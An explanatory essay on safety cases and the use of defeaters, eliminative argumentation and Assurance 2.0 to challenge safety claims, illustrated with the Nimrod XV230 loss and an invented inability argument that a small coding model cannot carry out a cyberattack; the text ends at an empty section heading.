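# Defeaters and eliminative argumentation as tools for challenging safety claims

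## Safety cases, claim trees and what a reviewer looks for

A safety case is a document that argues from evidence, step by step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. The organisation that builds or operates the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a customer or an internal board reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry first formally adopted the practice in 1965. The rail, offshore oil, defence and car industries now have their own versions. Engineers use the term "assurance case" when the argument may concern another property, such as security or availability.

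A reviewer reads a safety case to find where it fails. Some safety engineers record each reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference, which they call a defeater, and hold the case open until someone has answered it or explicitly accepted the remaining risk. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence by finding defeaters and removing them. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed, keeps a positive argument and also requires an active search for defeaters. Both methods take effort, so it matters whether they help reviewers find weak steps better than an ordinary safety case does. That depends on how an ordinary case works and where it tends to fail.

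### Building and reading a claim tree

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim that the system has some property, evidence about its design and construction, and an argument that this evidence is enough. Each step of the argument justifies one claim from the evidence or the smaller claims directly beneath it, and those smaller claims need steps of their own, until every branch ends in evidence. The result is a claim tree, with the top-level claim that the whole argument has to establish, sub-claims below it, and test reports and analyses at the bottom.

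The UK Ministry of Defence's guide *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows authors to start from the top-level claim and divide it until each piece is small enough to support, or to start from the evidence they already have and arrange it so that it leads up to the claim. Starting from the evidence is risky because nothing in the procedure prompts the author to ask which evidence is missing.

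Many steps also need a side claim, which justifies the step itself. Rushby's example is an aircraft element that is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. Its overall safety follows only if there are no other modes of operation. This condition is the side claim (Rushby calls it an assumption), and a reader who skips it can check all three sub-claims and still miss where the step fails. Even with its side claims, a step rarely amounts to proof. Rushby calls the usual kind of step inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the claim without guaranteeing it. Engineers have no generally agreed way of assessing such arguments.

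The two dominant notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the company Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. They look alike apart from the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. According to Rushby, the larger difference is in emphasis, as a CAE author may write a long justification for each step, while a GSN author tries to convey the overall argument through the diagram. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and an item of evidence is a "solution". The annex introducing GSN in the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), which covers a British military aircraft, also lists strategies (how the author splits a goal), assumptions, justifications and context.

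Authors draw these diagrams because the argument in a long prose case is hard to follow. *Safety Case Development* describes how the volume of low-level analysis in a large case can obscure the high-level reasoning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, prefers diagrams for similar reasons in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021).

In an invented example, a company offers a small language model, M, as a coding assistant and wants to show that M could not carry out a serious cyberattack by itself.

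- Top-level claim: small model M, used as a coding assistant, cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.
  - Sub-claim (a): such an attack needs every stage of a chain, from finding a way in to doing the damage.
  - Sub-claim (b): M cannot complete the chain.
    - Evidence: 0 successes in 50 test runs.
    - Side claim: the tests drew out M's full ability.

AI researchers call this an inability argument because the claim of safety is based on the model's inability to cause the harm. If (a) and (b) are both true, the top-level claim follows, but the case has several weaknesses.

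### Why frontier AI developers took the idea up

In older methods of assurance, investigators found out what had caused an accident, standards bodies wrote down practices that would prevent a repeat, and manufacturers showed that they had followed them. Rushby grants that this can work well (he knows of no serious airliner incident that anyone has traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements), but the record is weaker evidence about a system that does not resemble its predecessors. In a safety case, the developer instead explains why the evidence is sufficient for the particular system. This is appealing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because they have a short record and change quickly. The developer also holds most of the relevant knowledge. Kelly (2011), writing about engineering in general, lists this imbalance between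 developers and regulators among the problems of assurance, and a safety case requires the better-informed party to lay out its argument.

Feakins and colleagues trace how safety cases spread to AI. Two early papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justified safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in established industries. Since 2024, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety and the International AI Safety Report have drawn on both papers to define the term, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

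Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that borrowing the name makes sense only if the techniques come with it, and that the AI work diverges significantly from established practice. Engineers in other industries build the argument from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. AI developers tend to argue, once a model is finished, that they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Engineers would not call an aircraft safe merely because the test aircraft did not crash. This is a position paper by specialists in the older tradition, who may be somewhat territorial, but the description fits M's case exactly. All the evidence for M comes from tests on the finished model, so the argument can be no stronger than the search for dangerous behaviour behind those tests.

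### How a well-drawn tree hides a weak step

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after escaped fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

According to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct that ignited the fuel. BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team then rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of BAE's reports. Most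 of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The Nimrod safety case gives limited support for writing doubts down. BAE did list the fatal hazard, H73, as unresolved, but nobody analysed it properly, and the people responsible for checking the work read it carelessly or not at all. A list of open doubts helps only when someone has to resolve each one and someone competent checks how they did it. Haddon-Cave also blamed rushed work and misleading handover meetings, which no notation would fix. His inquiry followed a crash, so it examined a case that had failed and can't show how often ordinary safety cases fail.

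In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed twelve shortcomings in military safety cases. One was that their authors argued a platform was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. He called such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and worried that GSN could encourage them, since the author begins by writing the desired conclusion at the top. He therefore wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry was among the authorities that considered and rejected risk cases. He still called safety cases invaluable if people use them properly.

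The habit he described is confirmation bias, the tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that confirm what one already believes. SCSC's working group thinks that official definitions make it worse. The UK Military Aviation Authority, for example, asks for a "compelling" case that an air system is safe, and an author who takes this literally will gather supporting evidence and neglect the rest. Britain's nuclear regulator instead asks for a description of the risks and the measures against them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. In M's case the authors expected failure, saw fifty failures and stopped. Had they expected success, they would probably have blamed the test set-up and tried better prompts and tools.

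A diagram also shows only what its author put there. Haddon-Cave borrows an example from Kelly, a GSN goal that reads "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and points to the hazard log. A reviewer can check every entry in the log and learn nothing about the hazards that nobody identified. The Nimrod case did not address the absence of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes sat close together. M's tree has similar gaps. Sub-claim (a) may be false, because an attacker who buys a stolen password can skip the first stages of the chain. The tree contains no evidence for (a) or for the side claim about M's full ability. An unsupported box looks much like a supported one. Kelly called a related effect "the illusion of pictures", in which large coloured diagrams make both author and viewer overconfident.

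A reviewer also looks for reasoning that has been left out of the tree. The Ministry of Defence's guide advises that diagrams should need little supporting documentation beyond notes on context, assumptions and justifications. That keeps them readable, but it leaves little room to explain why a piece of evidence supports the claim above it. Feakins and colleagues found a published CAE framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. M's sub-claim (b) has the same defect. The evidence is "0 successes in 50 runs", but the claim is the much stronger "M cannot complete the chain". If M succeeded in 5% of attempts and the runs were independent, it would still fail all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. A company might have a good answer to this, such as that a 5% success rate is tolerable or that partial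 progress in the runs was too poor for 5% to be plausible, but the tree does not contain one.

Reviewers do not reliably catch flaws in safety cases. Haddon-Cave quotes Major Holden, a former inspector of railways, who complained to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail disaster that audits concentrated on paper trails and seldom examined whether the safety case itself was adequate.

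### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued the point about bias most forcefully, in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and elsewhere. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objections, including her objection to assembling assurance after the design is complete, and accepts that a good case must also explain why a system may be unsafe. In a passage that SCSC's guidance quotes, she proposes that certification should focus on "attempting to show that [the system] is unsafe".

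For M, this would change how the reviewer works. A reviewer who wants to confirm sub-claim (b) might ask for ten more runs, but ten more failures would add little support. A reviewer who assumes that M can complete the chain asks what the testers must have missed, then gives M better tools, more attempts and a starting point halfway along. One success refutes (b). This asymmetry between failures and successes is the main theoretical reason to expect recorded doubts to help, though a determined reviewer could work this way without recording anything.

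The SCSC working group accepts that arguing only for safety creates bias, but argues that a reviewer who looks only for danger is biased in the opposite direction. It proposes that an assurance case should argue for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system, much as a court hears prosecution and defence, and recommends that engineers ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?". It adds that a well-evidenced case that fails to establish its top-level claim is still a success, because the decision-maker learns something important from it. That seems right, although a developer with a launch date may disagree.

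Leveson herself trusts review less than her remedy suggests. In a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias, because the developer does not choose which information to show the regulator, but also that review cannot help when the underlying methods of analysis are inadequate. Others in the thread discussed her worry that a regulator who reads a safety case comes to adopt its author's way of thinking. Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is so strong, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf do not suffer from it badly. Settling that question would require data on how often approvals go wrong. Her case for required processes is also weaker for new technology, because, as Rushby points out, a list of required steps codifies experience with older systems. But her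 warning about inadequate methods applies directly to M. If nobody knows how to elicit a model's full ability, a reviewer can record that doubt and still be unable to resolve it.

### What it would mean to find weak steps better

"Better" could mean at least five things, and a method can do well on some while doing badly on others.

| Measure | What it means for M's case |
| --- | --- |
| More real flaws found | The reviewer notices both the missing support for (a) and the jump from 0 in 50 to "cannot" |
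| More important flaws found | The reviewer notices that the testers gave M poor tools, which could overturn the conclusion, before a mislabelled box, which could not |
| Flaws more exactly located | "The side claim about full ability has no evidence", as opposed to "the testing seems thin" |
| Fewer false alarms | The reviewer raises few objections that turn out to be wrong or irrelevant |
| Less time | The reviewer reaches the same findings in fewer hours |

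The first and fourth rows are in tension. Reviewers who must list doubts will list more of them, and some will be spurious, so a raw count of objections is a poor measure of how many real flaws they found. To separate real flaws from false alarms, a study needs an independent standard, such as errors that the experimenters planted in the case, the judgement of experts who did not see the reviewers' lists, or later events.

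Evidence on safety cases themselves is thin. Sujan et al. (2016), who compared practice in six British industries, note that earlier studies had found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool of regulatory oversight. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, observe that proponents have justified the practice with explicit theory and plausible common-sense arguments, and want researchers to identify the intermediate steps by which a safety case is supposed to work and then measure whether it does.

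The same gap affects the evidence on defeaters, which comes from four kinds of source. Theory can show that an unanswered doubt breaks an argument, but not that reviewers will think of the doubt. Experiments with people or language models can measure how many planted flaws are found and how many false alarms are raised, but usually on cases much smaller than a real one. Engineers who have used defeaters can report what they found on real projects, but generally without a matching team that worked the ordinary way. Outside reviews of frontier AI safety arguments, some with defeater lists and some without, come closest to the decisions at stake, but the reviewers examined different documents under different conditions, so direct comparisons are rough.

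## Defeaters and the method of eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University with funding from the US Department of Defense. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) asked how confident a reader should be in the claims of an assurance case, and why. They thought nobody had an adequate answer. Theirs combines two older ideas. Philosophers of argument had described the ways new information can defeat a reasonable conclusion. Philosophers of science had proposed eliminative induction, in which a hypothesis gains support as people rule out the ways it could be false.

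### Arguments that new information can defeat

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic is a poor model of everyday reasoning, in which true premises often support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In his best-known example, someone concludes that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda. This relies on the unstated rule that people born in Bermuda are British, which Toulmin called a warrant. The rule has exceptions, so a careful speaker says that Harry is "presumably" British and can list the conditions under which the conclusion would fail, which Toulmin called rebuttals. For example, both of Harry's parents might have been foreigners, or he might have since become an American.

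The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support it. His standard example of an undercutting defeater involves an object that looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose that reason, but you gain no reason to think the object is another colour, because red things also look red under a red lamp.

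If Harry gave up his citizenship, he isn't British, so this is a rebutting defeater. If his parents were foreigners without settled status in Bermuda, his birthplace doesn't make him British. But he could still have moved to the United Kingdom and become a citizen later, so his parents' status only undercuts the argument. *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken, 2009) adds attacks on the premises, called undermining.

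| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry's case | What follows if it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | The claim is false |
| Undercutting | The inference | Both parents were foreigners without settled status | The claim may be true, but birth in Bermuda doesn't support it |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The claim may be true, but the reason given for it is false |

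The kind of defeater matters to reviewers because it determines the repair. If a rebutting defeater is true, the developer has to change the system or the claim. If the defeater is undercutting or undermining, the system may be fine, but the developer needs better evidence or a better argument.

Goodenough and colleagues write the general form of such an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody can complete it. For example, a system may end up in an environment that its designers never considered. Goodenough and colleagues compare defeaters with hazards, which engineers also cannot list exhaustively, and settle for finding as many as is reasonable and practicable.

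### Gaining confidence by elimination

Francis Bacon objected in *Novum Organum* (1620) to generalising from favourable examples, because one contrary example can overturn the result. He preferred to use examples to reject candidate explanations. He rejected light as the essence of heat, for instance, because boiling water is hot but not bright and moonlight is bright but not hot. The thirty years of flights that convinced people the Nimrod was "safe anyway" were favourable examples of the sort Bacon distrusted, and they didn't rule out that escaped fuel could reach a hot pipe.

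The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed Bacon's approach into a way of grading support for a hypothesis. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can see colours. Bees that have found food on a blue card will come back to a blue card, but they might be remembering the place or responding to the card's smell or brightness. Repeating the same trial a hundred times eliminates none of these explanations. If the bees still choose the blue card, moving it eliminates memory of the place, covering it with glass eliminates smell, and surrounding it with grey cards of every shade eliminates brightness.

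If people have identified n reasons to doubt a hypothesis and eliminated i of them, Cohen calls i/n its "Baconian probability". An ordinary probability, which he calls Pascalian, runs from disproof at 0 to certainty at 1. A Baconian probability of 0/5 means that nobody has yet eliminated any of the five doubts, but the hypothesis may well be true. At 5/5, no identified doubt is left, although someone may later identify a sixth.

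Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein took their list of doubts from the theory of defeaters and their measure of confidence from Cohen. In their framework, a doubt counts only if it is a defeater of a particular argument.

### From a claim to its doubts, step by step

The 2012 report left the ordinary assurance case unchanged and added a separate "confidence case", which argued that the defeaters were false. The following year, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* combined claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters in one diagram, called a confidence map. Their 2015 report called the method eliminative argumentation. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent version. At least one company, BlackBerry QNX, has used the technique to certify an operating system.

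The procedure is roughly this:

1. Write the claim as a statement that is either true or false.
2. Ask what would show that it is false. Each answer is a rebutting defeater, and its text begins with "Unless".
3. For each defeater, find evidence or a further claim that would rule it out.
4. Write down the inference rule, the "if … then" sentence that leads from the evidence to the claim.
5. Look for circumstances in which the "if" part is true and the "then" part is still in doubt. These are undercutting defeaters, which also begin with "Unless".
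6. Look for reasons why the evidence itself may be wrong. These are undermining defeaters, which begin with "But".
7. Treat every new defeater as in step 3, until nobody has a credible doubt left or the remaining doubts are marked as unanswered.

Goodenough and colleagues apply this to a medical device with a keypad, where a mistyped setting could hurt a patient. One claim in the case is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The ordinary GSN version supports this claim with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no user errors.

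To build the confidence map, Goodenough and colleagues first ask what would show that the markings are ambiguous. Experts might find an ambiguous marking, or users might press the wrong key because they misread it. The design review is evidence against the first possibility and the logs are evidence against the second. But the reviewers may have looked at an old version of the keypad, which would undermine the review. They may also have done a poor job, in which case the fact that they found no ambiguity would not support the claim. Goodenough and colleagues address the possibility of a poor review with a further claim, that the review followed accepted practice for judging how people interact with machines. They stop there because they have no doubt about that claim.

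The logs are the weaker evidence. Someone may have recorded them inaccurately, and even accurate logs would be weak evidence if there were too few trials or if the keypad's users or their working conditions were unusual. Goodenough and colleagues consider the worries about inaccurate logs and too few trials eliminated, but leave open whether the users and conditions were typical.

In the GSN version, the branch ends at the logs, and nothing indicates that it matters who the users were. GSN does allow an author to add a claim about the choice of users. The confidence map shows the two unanswered doubts as red octagons attached to the rule "If no user errors were observed, the keypad markings are unambiguous".

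The method also changes what counts as good evidence. In an ordinary safety case, a successful test seems to add some support wherever the author puts it. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test is meaningless unless someone can name the doubt it removes. This standard is demanding, and useful to a reviewer who faces several hundred pages of test results.

### Why every inference rule invites a doubt

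A plain claim tree shows an inference only as a line between two boxes. Step 4 probably does the most to expose weak reasoning, because it writes the inference as a sentence that people can dispute. The rule above the keypad claims reads roughly "If the developers have mitigated every design error they identified, the keypad will not cause entry errors". The word "identified" makes the objection obvious, since the developers may have missed an error.

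Most rules in a safety case have this gap because they lead from a finite set of checks to a claim that goes further than the checks. Goodenough and colleagues say that a rule connecting a claim to its sub-claims will always have at least one undercutting defeater. An argument that the checks are complete can also be doubted. Diemert and colleagues describe an engineer who lists the ways a component can fail. When someone doubts that the list is complete, the engineer answers that experienced people drew it up with a systematic method. The answer is reasonable, but some doubt remains, and Diemert and colleagues say that the people who decide whether to accept the risk should be told about it.

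Sound evidence can still fall far short of supporting a safety claim. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) considers a claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The evidence is that static analysis, in which software tools look for mistakes in code without running it, found no errors. This finding is open to doubt, because the tools may be unable to detect some errors, someone may have used them incorrectly or left out part of the code, or someone may have dismissed a real error as a false alarm. Even if the finding is sound, the rule "if there are no statically detectable coding errors, the system is reliable" fails, because static analysis cannot detect timing errors, a confusing user interface or a mistake in the requirements. A reviewer who checks only the quality of the analysis would miss this larger problem.

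In practice, even a formal proof is usually open to defeaters. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) gives the example of a proof that an unauthenticated user cannot start an engine. The proof is about a mathematical model of the authentication protocol, and that model may differ from the real engine. The proof may also contain a bug, and the theorem may not express what people mean by "unauthenticated user".

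They make the same point with a right-angled triangle. Two sides measure 3 and 4, so by Pythagoras the third is 5, and the claim is that the real third side is within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence. If the sides are measured to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, the real third side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66%. The claim fails even though the proof is correct, because the fault is in the rule that connects the drawing to the object.

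An inference rule that is true by definition needs no further evidence. The 2012 report gives an example about egregious errors, which are mistakes that make every execution of the faulty code fail. If each of a program's four blocks of code has run successfully at least once, then by definition no block contains an egregious error. Goodenough and colleagues still write an undercutting defeater for this rule, "There are conditions under which the inference rule is invalid", and then refute it with a deductive proof. The next rule up, from "no error in any block" to "no error in the program", has a real defeater, because the analyst may have overlooked a block.

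### How a branch ends

An author could keep raising doubts indefinitely. Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people new to the method, but reply that ordinary safety cases are also open to new doubts, only less visibly. In a confidence map, a shaded circle ends a branch where the author considers the defeater or claim above it so obvious that no credible doubt remains. A diamond marks a branch that still needs work.

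Later practice uses short labels. In the version Diemert and colleagues describe, "OK" marks evidence that the author accepts without further doubt, "Res" marks a defeater that the author accepts as residual doubt, and "UNA" marks evidence that is not yet available. They illustrate the first two with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One doubt is that the temperature may not drop far enough, and they mark the evidence against it "OK". Another is that the air may be too dry. A storm over the Pacific counts against dryness, but the wind could change or the storm could miss the city. There is evidence against both possibilities, but each time they mark a remaining doubt about that evidence "Res".

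These labels are judgements, and a biased author can write "OK" too early as easily as leave out a doubt. But the labels let a reviewer see where the judgements are. "Res" needs particular care, since a reviewer can't tell from the mark alone why the remaining risk is tolerable.

A defeater is sustained if it turns out to be true. If a system occasionally fails in the cold, the claim that it works reliably is false, and Goodenough and colleagues see only two options, making it work in the cold or restricting the claim to temperatures above freezing. Goodenough later listed more responses to contrary evidence. A developer can also show that the evidence is mistaken, for example because the reported error was not an error, or accept it and live with less confidence. Restricting the claim often takes the least work, but someone then has to make sure that nobody uses the system in the cold.

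In the original method, only eliminating defeaters could support a claim, and an author could not divide a claim into sub-claims as in an ordinary tree. Diemert and colleagues allow claims to be divided, reporting that this is useful in practice when a claim is complex.

### What the count measures

Goodenough and colleagues summarise a map by counting how many of the identified defeaters are eliminated. They count only the defeaters nearest the ends of the branches, because eliminating those also eliminates the more general doubts above them. The keypad map has eight defeaters, six of them at the ends. Four of the six are eliminated, which is written as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". For a claim with sub-claims, they pool the defeaters of all the sub-claims, count any shared ones once and add those that attack the step from the sub-claims to the claim.

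The count is not a fraction, because reducing 2|4 to 1|2 would hide that two doubts are still unanswered. The count also has little to do with how likely the claim is to be true. In the four-block program, suppose that one block in a thousand contains an egregious error. The program is then free of such errors with probability 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996 before testing, and 0.999 after one successful test that runs three of the four blocks. The same test raises the count of eliminated rebutting defeaters from 0|4 to 3|4.

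The same test can also produce different counts. This program has only two routes, and the test follows one of them. An author who argues that no route contains an error has two rebutting defeaters and a count of 1|2. An author who argues the same about blocks has a count of 3|4. Both have run the same test and have the same thing left to check, so Goodenough and colleagues warn against comparing counts between arguments. More evidence of the same kind does not change the count either. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt about the failure rate, the count is the same after 30,000.

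Another limitation is that every defeater counts once, however likely or serious it is. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged this in 2012 and planned to work on it. A year later they wrote that the denominator "is not so interesting" and that readers should look at the number of doubts left. So the useful product is the list of unanswered doubts, each attached to a particular box, and the number is little more than a label for that list. Doubts that nobody listed don't appear in either. Diemert and colleagues instead grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high. In their example of a sorting program, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that the program has no defect, and a formal proof would raise this to high.

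### The argument for model M, rewritten

M's plain tree had a top-level claim, sub-claims (a) and (b), one piece of evidence and one side claim. The version below keeps the sub-claims, as Diemert and colleagues allow, and adds inference rules and defeaters. C stands for a claim, Ev for evidence, IR for an inference rule, and R, UC and UM for rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters.

- C1: small model M, used as a coding assistant, cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.
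  - IR1: if such an attack needs every stage of a chain, and M cannot complete the chain, then M cannot carry out the attack.
    - UC1: unless the rule fails under some condition. **Refuted** (the rule is a deduction).
  - C2, sub-claim (a): such an attack needs every stage of the chain.
    - R2: unless a stolen password lets an attacker skip the early stages. **Sustained** (criminals sell stolen passwords).
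  - C3, sub-claim (b): M cannot complete the chain.
    - R3: unless M completes the chain in a test run.
      - Ev3: 0 successes in 50 test runs.
        - UM3a: but the testers ran a different version of M from the one on offer. **Refuted** (the digital fingerprints of the two files match).
        - UM3b: but the scoring program overlooked a success. **Refuted** (two engineers read all 50 logs and found none).
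    - IR3: if M completes the chain in none of 50 test runs, M cannot complete it.
      - UC3a: unless M succeeds too rarely for 50 runs to show it. **Open.**
      - UC3b: unless the tests failed to draw out M's full ability. **Open.**

Six of the seven defeaters, all except R3, are at the ends of branches, because UM3a and UM3b refine R3. Three of these six are refuted, so the count for C1 is 3|6. This count treats the sustained R2 the same as the open UC3a and UC3b, although R2 shows that one of the claims is false, while the open defeaters show only that nobody has done the work to resolve them yet.

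The company must address R2, and can do so by restricting sub-claim (a) to say that an attack needs every stage after the first break-in. This refutes R2, because the revised claim already allows for the stolen password. For IR1 to still work, sub-claim (b) must also change to "M cannot complete the chain from the first break-in onwards".

This is a problem for the evidence because all 50 runs started at the beginning of the chain. If M got stuck at the break-in every time, the runs don't show what it would do once inside. The revised rule therefore has a third undercutting defeater, UC3c, "unless M failed only at the stages that a stolen password would let it skip." The count is now 4|7. Read as a fraction, this would be progress, from 50% to 57%, but both versions leave three doubts unanswered, and in the revised version all three are attached to IR3.

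In the plain tree, IR3 was only a line between two boxes, and nothing marked it as the weakest step in the argument. UC3b was the unsupported side claim. A careful reader could have noticed both weaknesses. UC3c is harder to find by reading the tree, because it appears only when someone traces how a change to sub-claim (a) affects the evidence on another branch. Anyone who invents an example can make it work out neatly, though, and a company that wanted to release M might never have written R2 down.

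Each of the three open defeaters needs a different experiment. For UC3c, the testers can start new runs with M already logged in to the target. For UC3b, they can give M better tools and prompts, though it is hard to know when to stop.

Addressing UC3a requires more runs and a different claim, because no number of failures can show that M's chance of success is exactly zero. Goodenough and colleagues recommend putting the desired degree of certainty into the claim. If the runs are independent, 50 failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 6%. To rule out rates above 1%, the testers would need 299 runs without a success. The company would also have to argue that a 1% chance per attempt is tolerable. That argument would need its own inference rule, which would have the obvious undercutting defeater "unless an attacker can run M several hundred times."

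## How Assurance 2.0 records and resolves doubts

Assurance 2.0 keeps the positive argument that the original form of eliminative argumentation gave up. Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, designed it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they explained that developers saw assurance as slow and costly, and that assurance cases were "floundering" on new kinds of system, such as autonomous ones driven by machine learning. They proposed making the argument stricter.

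### Five kinds of step

In an ordinary claim tree, the writer may connect the boxes in any way that seems sensible. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call blocks.

| Block | What it does | In M's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "M cannot complete the chain" becomes "M completes it in at most 6% of attempts" |
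| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one thing or property to a claim about another | From "no successes in 50 runs" to "at most 6% of attempts, with 95% confidence" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list, such as components, hazards or periods of time | One sub-claim for each kind of target |
| Calculation | Works out a value in one claim from values in others | The chance of a success in 100 attempts, from the chance in one |
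| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what somebody measured | From the test logs to "no successes in 50 runs" |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, expect a typical case to start at the top with concretion, work down through substitutions and end in evidence, decomposing claims wherever there is a list of items to cover. Because the set of blocks is small, reviewers can ask standard questions about each kind. At every decomposition, for example, they should ask whether the list is complete.

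Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims and side claim together guarantee the claim above. Most steps in ordinary safety cases are inductive, and they object that an inductive step always contains an unnamed doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive. In M's case, the step from "no successes in 50 runs" to a claim about M's success rate needs side claims, such as that the runs were independent and that the tests drew out M's full ability.

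Goodenough and colleagues hold that a rule connecting a claim to its sub-claims always has at least one undercutting defeater. Assurance 2.0 keeps that doubt but moves it from the line between two boxes in the argument diagram into a box of its own, which someone has to support with evidence. An author who can't yet identify what is missing can add a side claim that reads "something missing here", which stays unsupported as a reminder. Bloomfield and Rushby tolerate an inductive step if nobody can make it deductive, as long as the author records the gap.

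Bloomfield and Rushby read a finished case as an informal proof, an approach called natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism, because everyday debate does not work like a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride", since a safety case is supposed to be more rigorous than a debate. They call an argument valid if its pieces fit together, which software can check, and sound if there is also good reason to accept each piece, which people have to judge.

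They also try to keep the argument small enough to judge. In an example from the NASA researcher Michael Holloway, a teenager wants his father to agree that a friend, Tim, is a safe driver. The argument is that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might affect his driving. The father may wonder whether these four points are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write and review a separate "theory" of young men's driving, so the argument would only need to show that the theory is credible and applies to Tim. This works well where a theory exists, but there is no accepted theory to cite for M's side claim about full ability.

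### Confidence that new information would not overturn

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, used philosophy to decide how well a safety claim must be justified. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock is a problem for that definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

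One repair is to require an indefeasible justification, one with no defeater that would make the belief unjustified if we learned of it. Alice's justification fails this test because the clock has stopped. But suppose you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother says that Tom is away and his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Learning only of her statement would have shaken your belief, though it shouldn't count against it, so philosophers have to exclude defeaters that have defeaters of their own. Rushby leaves that problem to them. Because engineers can't compare their beliefs with the truth, he asks only that nobody can imagine new information that would make them withdraw their acceptance of the case.

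One objection is that people may spend a lot of time on doubts that come to nothing. Rushby answers that in a truly indefeasible case such doubts are quick to dismiss, since the authors have already dealt with them or with something similar. He says much the same about reviewers who raise trivial objections. His answer is fair for a finished case, but it doesn't help authors who are still trying to find out whether their case is indefeasible.

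Another objection is that nobody can think of everything. Rushby replies that the standard is valuable because it is so demanding, since authors must argue that they have thought of everything. Still, what people can imagine depends on who they are and how hard they try.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

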